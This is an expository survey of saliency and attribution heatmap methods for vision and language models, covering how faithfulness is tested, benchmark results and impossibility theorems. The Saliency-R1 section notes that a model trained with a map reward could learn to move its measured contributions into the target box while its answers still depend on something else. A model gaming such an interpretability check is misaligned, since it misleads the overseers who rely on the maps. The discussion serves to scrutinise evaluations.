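In the two-token example, sums of 2.2 and 0 give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the result of 1 has a relevance of 1, the weight of 0.1 receives a relevance of 0.5 and the weight of 0.9 receives 0. The softmax rule then gives the sum of 2.2 a relevance of 2.2 × (0 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about −1. The negative value correctly indicates that this token lowers the result.

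Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by removing tokens in order from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
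| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout did worse than random scores on the language model, the kind of model Abnar and Zuidema warned about. AttnLRP did best in all three columns and takes about as much compute as one backward pass. On the vision transformer, it needed an additional rule to reduce noise, with a setting that the user has to tune. *Revisiting LRP* criticises such methods for ignoring the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position, which loses some of the relevance during the backward pass.

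These methods address the criticism that attention weights ignore the target output and the value vectors. But their explanations aren't unique, since two networks with the same predictions can have different maps.

### An officer's cap and the paths to an answer

Current models often write several sentences of reasoning before they answer. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, so an image patch can affect the answer indirectly, through the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, a method for tracing these effects.

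In one example, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap, which covers a small part of an image divided into 176 patches. The cap ranks only 164th by direct influence on the answer. The model had already used the cap when it wrote words such as "wearing" and "badge", and the answer depended on those words. Following only the strongest path from each patch to the answer raises the cap to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd.

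For example, suppose the cap has a direct influence of 0.01 on the answer. It also influences ten words of the reasoning by 0.2 each, and each of those words influences the answer by 0.3. Each indirect path then contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the cap's total influence is 0.01 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.61. A background patch with a direct influence of 0.1 and no indirect paths would rank above the cap by direct influence and by strongest path, but far below it by total influence.

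VTRACE first estimates the direct influence of every token on every later one. It multiplies attention weights by a measure of how well the information from the earlier token matches the update that the later token receives, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the layers. These numbers form a matrix W, which the method scales so that its largest entry is about 1. The sum over all paths is

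R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W² contains the paths with two steps, W³ those with three, and so on. Influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the series ends and software can compute the sum exactly. The setting γ determines how much long paths count, and changing it can change the ranking.

The cap's rank alone doesn't prove that the model relied on the cap. Deletion and insertion tests provide better evidence. Yuan and colleagues removed or restored tokens in order of score and measured the probability of the model's original response. On a set of visual questions called MMStar, restoring image patches in VTRACE's order gave 0.600, compared with 0.563 for AttnLRP and 0.539 for rollout (higher is better).

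### One scale for patches and words

Ranking image patches and words together requires scores on a common scale. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in an image, but two earlier methods placed no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Many of those tokens were answer-option letters, punctuation and words from the question. A reader could easily conclude that the model had guessed from the text.

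VTRACE makes two corrections. When it calculates direct influence, it subtracts the average information carried by all patches from each patch, and the average for all words from each word. This leaves what is specific to each token. It then measures how much the image and the text matter as wholes. It blanks out the image, the text, and both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If these drops are D_image, D_text and D_both, the image's contribution is

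φ_image = ½(D_image + D_both − D_text)

and the text's contribution follows by swapping the two. These are Shapley values for a game with two players. With drops of 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 6 for both, the image gets 1.5 and the text 4.5. VTRACE then multiplies all patch scores by one factor, so that their sum is a third of the sum of the word scores. The order among the patches stays the same.

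With both corrections, seven of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the dog example are image patches. As with every removal method, the result depends on what replaces the blanked-out tokens. VTRACE uses the embedding of the padding token, which normally fills unused space. Even so, the balance between image and text is now based on a measurement of the model's output, whereas the raw scores had no common unit.

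### Attribution graphs for written reasoning

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a similar calculation to trace language models' answers back to the prompt. In an attribution graph, each token or sentence is a node, and arrows run from earlier nodes to the later ones they influence. Any method that scores the influence of inputs on a single output can supply the arrows' strengths. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the strengths of the arrows into each generated node add up to one. With these strengths in a matrix A, the total influence along all paths is A(I − A)⁻¹.

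Suppose 0.2 of the influence on an answer comes from one sentence of the prompt and 0.8 comes from a sentence of the reasoning, which itself depends entirely on a second sentence of the prompt. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would credit only the first prompt sentence. The graph assigns 0.2 to the first prompt sentence and 0.8 to the second. Walker and Ewetz report that adding the graph improved existing methods by up to 40 per cent on average on tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

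The graph can look more complete than it is. Because the weights on the arrows into a node always add up to one, a sentence that the model could have written from general knowledge gets as much total influence as one copied from the prompt. Discarding the negative scores also removes evidence against a step. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct picture of the model's internal computation.

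### An audit of medical models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined heatmaps for models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They tested the medical model MedGemma-4B in its original form and after two kinds of additional training. They also tested the general model Qwen3-VL and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and used two X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps for comparison. The main image collections were PadChest, which had 637 cases with boxes radiologists drew around the findings, and CheXlocalize, which had 643 samples with exact outlines.

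The attention maps average the weights from the last text token to each image patch over the heads and the middle layers. To show which patches mattered, a second map records how much the model's preference for its answer fell when each cell of a 16 by 16 grid was covered in turn. This takes 256 runs per image. For Qwen3-VL, the grid was 8 by 8 to save memory. The two maps were then compared by rank correlation.

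| Model on PadChest | Correlation of attention with the effect of covering | Attention inside the box | Effect of covering inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.10 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, training on a few layers | −0.05 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, training on all layers | −0.17 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

All the correlations are close to zero, so attention gives almost no information about which patches matter. Only LLaVA-RAD's is positive, but the model gives the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so the image has hardly any effect for attention to match. Attention understates how much MedGemma's answers depend on the region that radiologists marked, and overstates it for Qwen3-VL.

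Other methods did no better with MedGemma. Rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 when Sadanandan and Behzadan used the absolute size of each effect. AttnLRP was not among the six methods they tested.

On CheXlocalize, no method placed more than 22 per cent of a vision-language model's heatmap inside the radiologists' outlines. Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast this with the X-ray classifiers, whose maps matched the correct outlines significantly better than shuffled ones on every measure. Two results weaken this contrast. One of the classifiers also had only 20.9 per cent of its map inside the outlines, and in insertion tests the classifier they tested beat random scores by just 0.024, which was also the upper limit for the vision-language models. They do not report whether the classifiers' heatmaps correlate with the effects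 of covering parts of the image, so it is unknown whether a good heatmap would pass the audit's most important test.

Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears twice, and a patch may be larger than a small finding. On a third collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that these attention maps are unreliable, but not that they consistently highlight the wrong place.

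A model with a poor map may also still be using the right region. CheXagent, another specialist X-ray model, doesn't expose the necessary attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of covering the marked finding with that of covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the finding had a much larger effect, but on PadChest the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

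### Maps for a written prompt

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lets users get a heatmap for any phrase. It converts an image and a text into embeddings in the same space and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. Grad-CAM or gradient-weighted attention can use this similarity as the target output, and so produce a map for "snake" without a classifier that has a snake class. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) shows such a map for Franz von Stuck's painting *Adam and Eve*.

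Schneider compared seven methods on artworks in which people had drawn boxes around figures and symbols. The best method, CLIP Surgery, changes how CLIP processes the image to reduce noise in the map. On the IconArt collection, a box around the area it highlighted matched the hand-drawn box for 66 per cent of large objects but only 9 per cent of small ones. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least 30 per cent of their combined area. Each method used the colour threshold that gave it the best result, so ordinary users should expect lower scores. Small objects matter in art history because an attribute such as a lily can identify a saint.

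Text-prompted maps also light up for things that aren't there. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, asked for "sheep" in a picture of a horse and a dog, and the usual methods highlighted the animals anyway. They trace this to CLIP's text embeddings, which overlap even for different things. Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.59, and no pair had a cosine of zero. If a map depends linearly on the text embedding, then

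map("sheep") = cos θ × map("dog") + map(the part of "sheep" not shared with "dog")

where θ is the angle between the two text embeddings. With a cosine of 0.6, the map for "sheep" contains the map for "dog" at 60 per cent strength. The equation is only approximate for methods that aren't linear in the text embedding.

Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes whatever the "sheep" embedding shares with a list of related concepts, then computes the map from what is left. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, this raised the average overlap from 48.2 to 51.6 per cent when the prompt named an object in the picture. The overlap stayed at about 40 per cent when the prompt named something absent. The method therefore widened the gap in overlap between right and wrong prompts mainly by improving the maps for right ones.

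Bilgiç and colleagues also showed heatmaps to 200 participants and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants rated their confidence and, once they knew the correct class, their trust in the explanation. Accuracy, confidence and trust were all higher with the projection. This is evidence that the projection makes it easier for people to tell which prompt a heatmap belongs to, which is useful when searching a picture.

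Whether the original "sheep" map was wrong depends on what it is meant to explain. If the dog's fur raises CLIP's similarity score for "sheep", a faithful explanation of that score should highlight the dog. A user who wants to know why CLIP returned this picture in a search for "sheep" needs that map. The projected embedding has a different score, and its map comes closer to showing what in the picture suggests a sheep rather than a dog or a horse.

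### Rewarding a model for its map

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses heatmaps to train a model. The researchers collected about 8,000 questions about images, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. During training, the model writes several responses to each question and receives a reward for a correct answer, for the required format, and for the share of its heatmap inside the box. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

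Training needs a heatmap for every response, so each one has to take little compute. Gong and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the value vector and then by the output weights for the generated word. This gives each patch's direct contribution to the word's score, so a patch with a zero value vector contributes nothing. To include the reasoning, they multiply the attention weights from the image to the reasoning by those from the reasoning to the answer. They acknowledge that more faithful maps may exist, although theirs did better than AttnLRP and rollout in deletion tests on image captions.

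| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Share of the map inside the box | Highest value inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement occurs even without the map reward. Adding it to the same training made answers 1.5 per cent better on average across nine sets of questions. A model rewarded only for its maps, not for correct answers, came within 0.6 per cent of the full version.

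These gains suggest that the training changed how the model uses images, not just how its maps look. But a well-placed map is weaker evidence once training has rewarded it, because the model could learn to shift the measured contributions into the box while its answers still depend on something else. Gong and colleagues ran their deletion tests on a smaller model without this training. Covering the boxed region and comparing the effect on answers before and after training would show whether the answers now depend more on that region.

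## Testing whether a heatmap describes the model

A network might label photographs "boat" because of the water if almost every boat in its training photographs was afloat. For a picture of a rowing boat on a lake, a correct heatmap would then be red over the lake and blank over the boat. Most viewers would think the method had failed, and would find an incorrect map with red over the boat more convincing.

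The lake map is faithful to what the output depends on. The boat map is plausible but not faithful, and it has good localisation because it overlaps the region that people would mark as the boat. Researchers can measure localisation with hand-drawn outlines and plausibility by asking people. They usually have nothing comparable to check faithfulness against, because they don't know what the network depends on. The network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prevented from using the bottom of its images is a rare exception.

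Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that earlier research had used information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, to predict tumour type in a widely used collection of brain scans. If a classifier relied on those cues, a faithful heatmap would look wrong to a radiologist.

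Tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and adds that a check is useful only if it could refute the explanation.

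### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap describes a network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests:

- Model randomisation replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through the layers. After each step, it compares the new heatmap with the original.
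- Data randomisation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains another network on them. This network memorises the wrong labels, with over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but can only guess on new ones. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two failing methods hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a neural network.

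Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible in both maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply the gradients by values derived from the photograph, so its shapes can appear in the map whatever the gradients are. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed much higher when they used absolute values, so a viewer who sees only absolute values could easily mistake a randomized network's map for the original.

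Yona and Greenfeld object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the maps for a trained network and a random one can be alike because both are correct. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network's output may depend on the digit's pixels too. They therefore built tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The guided backpropagation map for the trained network marked only the espresso, while the map for a random network marked both photographs. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this check, as did the plain gradient.

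Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. They judged their maps by eye, which the original paper warns against, but the espresso example is enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights.

The outcome also depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two maps. The original paper used SSIM, an index that compares images patch by patch, among other measures. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that SSIM is very low when the maps are noisy, even if the noise contains no information. Methods that produce noisy maps therefore do best on the check, and the paper advises against using it to rank methods.

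Cosine similarity has the opposite fault: it can stay high when the ranking of cells changes. If two cells score 5 and 6 in one map and 6 and 5 in another, the cosine is still 0.98. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer with a built-in heatmap for medical images and reports what happened when all its weights were randomised. The new map had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

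Passing both tests is weak evidence that a heatmap describes the model, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

Deletion and insertion tests compare the heatmap with the network's behaviour. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them in this form:

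1. Rank the pixels or patches by importance score.
2. For deletion, replace them with a fill such as grey or blur, the most important first, and record the target output after each step.
3. For insertion, start with an image that is all fill and restore the original pixels in the same order.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels changed, and compute the area under each curve.

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Suppose the boat photograph has four regions of equal size, and the network's output is 0.9 when the lake is visible and 0.1 when it isn't.

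| Order of importance | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, boat, sky, jetty | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Boat, lake, sky, jetty | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The map that looks wrong does better on both tests. But the tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether the lake's score should be two or a hundred times the boat's.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used these tests in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* to find out whether a small network's answers depended on the hand or on the background. The network recognises 38 hand signs with 96.4 per cent accuracy. The results are averages over 200 test images, with a blurred image as the fill.

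| Order of importance | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM++ highlighted compact spots on the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little of the area around it. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper but less faithful, apparently because the network also used the rest of the hand. Grad-CAM also passed a randomisation check, as its maps became almost uniform when Ahmed and Syfullah randomised the network's final stage and classifier.

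This is good evidence that the maps contain information about the network, but random order is a weak baseline because it scatters the changed pixels over the whole image. If the hand is usually near the middle, a map that simply marks the centre of every image might also beat random order. The randomisation check covered only the last layers, and the paper presents its result as pictures rather than similarity scores.

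### How the fill changes the ranking

The choice of fill can decide which method does best. Take the linear score 3a + 0.5b again, with a = 0.1 and b = 4. If the fill is zero, replacing a changes the score by 0.3 and replacing b changes it by 2, so a good map should rank b first, as gradient times input does. If the fill is instead the original value plus random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is 1.5 for a and 0.25 for b, so a good map should rank a first, as the plain gradient does.

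*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this kind of result for linear models in general. The best possible methods are gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion with a fill of zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with added noise. In effect, the zero fill tests for contribution and the noise tests for sensitivity, so a method can fail a test because it measures the other property.

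They also computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably with the fill. Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fills, but worryingly, this was because 80 per cent of the insertion score built up while the images were still very unlike the network's training data. Insertion starts with an image that is nothing but fill, so a method can do well by quickly making the image look natural to the network. In deletion, 80 per cent of the score built up while the images still resembled photographs.

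A good fill would remove information without producing strange images, but Picard and colleagues found that the usual fills do one well but the other poorly. With most of them, the network confidently labelled an image containing only the fill. Picard and colleagues propose using an artificial image, optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This fill balances the two aims better, but a separate one has to be optimised for each network.

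In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined the problem on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They tested three constant fills and attention masking, which needs no fill because it leaves the removed patches out of the attention calculation. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Order of importance | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
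|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When patches are replaced with black, no method clearly beats random order. The black value lay outside the range of the test scans, so the output probably collapsed whichever patches the test replaced. With attention masking, all three methods beat random order by a wide margin. The ranking of Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout changes between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the changes could be due to chance.

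The study also shows that Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention maps came from information about the target class. Plain attention maps ignore the class, so for a fair comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than plain rollout's 0.413.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with strange images is to train a network on them, as Hooker and colleagues did in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the data, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy falls. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the scores pointed to useful information. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods did little better than random rankings.

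But ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap describes. If the water is missing from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise the boats themselves, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The lake map would then fail the test, even though it correctly describes the original network. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer, because a boat-shaped blank still shows that there was a boat. Later research found that filling removed areas with a constant value can distort the results, which led to tests with more natural fills, such as ROAD.

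### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations of the same output is better. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output score falls when one removes the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how far it falls when one keeps only those words. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

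| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "cried" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

"Superb" is the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, but "cried" is better when measured by comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls measures that disagree in this way rank non-equivalent, and concludes that the choice of measure partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

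Akter and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they tried to improve heatmaps through training. They trained a classifier on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with and without an additional objective. Under this objective, flipping or cropping a scan should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The training didn't use the tumour outlines.

| | Ordinary training | With the additional objective |
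|---|---|---|
| Highest value inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localisation improved for all three types of tumour. One faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Both changes are smaller than the typical variation between the five rounds of training and testing, so they are not evidence of a real change in faithfulness. A radiologist comparing the maps by eye would probably still conclude that the new ones explain the network better.

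*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that could rely on a planted shortcut. Training that made the networks more robust to changes in the shortcut sometimes made their heatmaps less faithful.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Researchers developed most heatmap methods on convolutional networks, and many users now apply them to transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. The table shows how often the map's highest value fell inside a box around the object. A random point would land there about 61 per cent of the time.

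| | ResNet-50, convolutional | ViT-B/16, standard transformer | EfficientViT-B2, simplified attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97% | 49% | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| Plain gradient | 82% | 65% | 66% |

The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. A method's performance on ResNet-50 is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on a transformer.

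High percentages are easier to reach because the boxes are large and usually central. On a transformer called Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest value was inside the box for every photograph, but only 51 per cent of the map lay within the object's exact outline. No method exceeded 60 per cent on any network by this stricter measure.

The results above concern localisation. To measure faithfulness, Nishankar and colleagues calculated a correlation to test whether changing pixels with higher scores has a larger effect on the output. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. The settings may partly explain these results. Each trial changed only 224 values, less than half a per cent of the image, which may have been too few to change the output much. The researchers had also converted all scores to absolute values,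 so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a method that is faithful on convolutional networks is also faithful on transformers.

### A fairer comparison for language models

Deleting words can leave unnatural text, so an earlier test for language models sets the embeddings of randomly chosen words to zero instead. Each word's importance score is its probability of being kept, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. The test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

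Some tests keep each word of the prompt with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with generally high scores. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order. But the test keeps 1.8 words on average with the first method and 1.26 with the second, so the first may do better only because the model receives more of the prompt.

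Their correction raises the scores s of each method to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same average share π of the m words:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

In the example, squaring the high scores gives exactly the low ones, so the two methods produce the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for values of π between 0 and 1.

On Llama and Mistral models, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well at finding words whose removal changes the output. No method was consistently best at finding words that are sufficient by themselves. The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a prompt full of zero embeddings is still an unusual input.

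### Heatmaps that change when the output doesn't

Someone can also alter a heatmap on purpose. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues in which changes to an image too small to notice altered its heatmap. One way to do this is to choose a target picture M and search for a small change d to the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖map(x + d) − M‖² + λ × (F(x + d) − F(x))²

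The left part makes the heatmap more like the target picture, the right part keeps the output F steady, and λ sets the balance between them. The search can succeed because a network's slope can change sharply while its output barely changes. This attack alters only the image, whereas Kindermans and colleagues had to adjust the network to put a cat in their heatmaps. A company that wanted to hide its network's reliance on water could show an auditor photographs altered so that their heatmaps mark the boats.

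A plain gradient map of the altered photograph still shows the correct derivatives for that photograph, so the altered map isn't necessarily wrong. But it may not hold for other photographs that look the same.

Heatmaps can be unstable even without an attack. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the maps changed when they made small random changes to the image. For Grad-CAM++, the average change was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on the standard transformer, though a few extreme images account for much of the difference. Attention rollout was the most stable method on that transformer, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a blank map would also be perfectly stable.

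### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for a whole family of methods that includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. Their argument has these premises:

1. The method is complete. Its scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the average output for the baseline.
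2. The method is linear. If a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The model may come from a rich class of functions. Near the input it can behave in any of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and farther away it can follow any simple shape made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
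4. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image does.
5. The user wants to know how the output would respond if a feature changed within that neighbourhood.

Therefore no rule that uses only the scores can be relied on to answer the user's question better than guessing.

The last line has an exact form. A rule's sensitivity is its rate of correct answers when the model has the behaviour in question, its specificity is the rate when the model doesn't, and both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

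sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. But if x increases slightly from 1, F rises and G falls. The score can't distinguish the two models because it depends on what happens between the baseline and the input, while the user is asking only about what happens near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result by constructing such pairs for any behaviour near the input and any score.

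The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the methods' scores with the measured effect of changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which few users ask about, so they are weaker evidence about larger regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

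The scores still have meaning despite the theorem, since integrated gradients correctly divides the difference in output between a photograph and a black image, by its own definition. But it is a mistake to read a positive score as "more of this would raise the output", or a score of zero as "this has no effect on the output". The plain gradient does show such effects reliably for small enough changes. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete.

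For larger changes, users can run the model repeatedly. Suppose a change in output matters if it is at least ε, the feature can move by up to δ, and the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. After n runs with randomly chosen values, the probability of detecting that the feature matters is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 92 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, however. For ten pixels that contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a guarantee of over 90 per cent.

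Other theorems establish similar limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can meet all of the paper's requirements at once, including faithfulness and stability.

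### A test for "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the user's task before choosing a method. Elisha and colleagues similarly propose stating the question each heatmap is meant to answer. They sort these questions by whether the user has an alternative in mind, such as a shih-tzu rather than a husky, and by whether the class is narrow, like husky, or broad, like dog.

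An ordinary deletion test tracks only the probability of "husky", so it can't assess a map that is meant to explain the choice between two breeds. For such a map, Elisha and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 10 per cent and track the gap

p(shih-tzu) − p(husky)

A larger area under this curve means that the map has found what favours the husky over the shih-tzu. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

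| Region removed | Husky | Shih-tzu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Muzzle | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A map explaining why the model chose "husky" should rank the muzzle first, because removing it lowers the husky's probability the most. A map explaining why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" should rank the fur first. Gradient methods can produce the second map directly by using the husky's score minus the shih-tzu's as the target output.

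## Turning scores into colours on images and words

Tests of faithfulness use the scores, but people see a picture that software makes by changing those scores in several steps. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for maps with one score per image patch. The software arranges the scores in a square, enlarges the square to the size of the image, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and lays the result over the image. Other procedures also merge colour channels, drop negative scores, cap the highest ones or smooth the map.

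### Merging channels and dropping signs

Adding up the absolute values is only one way to merge a pixel's three scores for red, green and blue. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports that researchers have no agreed rule for combining them, and tries ten. Suppose a pixel's three scores are 3, −2 and −2. Here is what five such rules make of them:

| Rule | Combined score |
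|---|---|
| Sum, with negative results set to zero | 0 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 1 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 |
| Sum of squares | 17 |

The paper tested the rules on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions about a single object, such as what colour it is. Summing the squares did best when measured by the share of the total score that fell on the right object, while taking the largest absolute value did best when measured by how many of the top-scoring pixels lay on it. Squaring has a built-in advantage when measuring the share of the total score, because it exaggerates differences. If the object scores 4 and the background 2, the object's share is 67 per cent before squaring and 80 per cent after, although neither the network nor the method has changed.

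Taking absolute values gives evidence for and against the label the same colour. In *A Note about*, a reply to the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) report that the integrated gradients scores for parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomised a network's weights. A map of absolute values can't show this change of sign. They recommend showing positive and negative scores separately.

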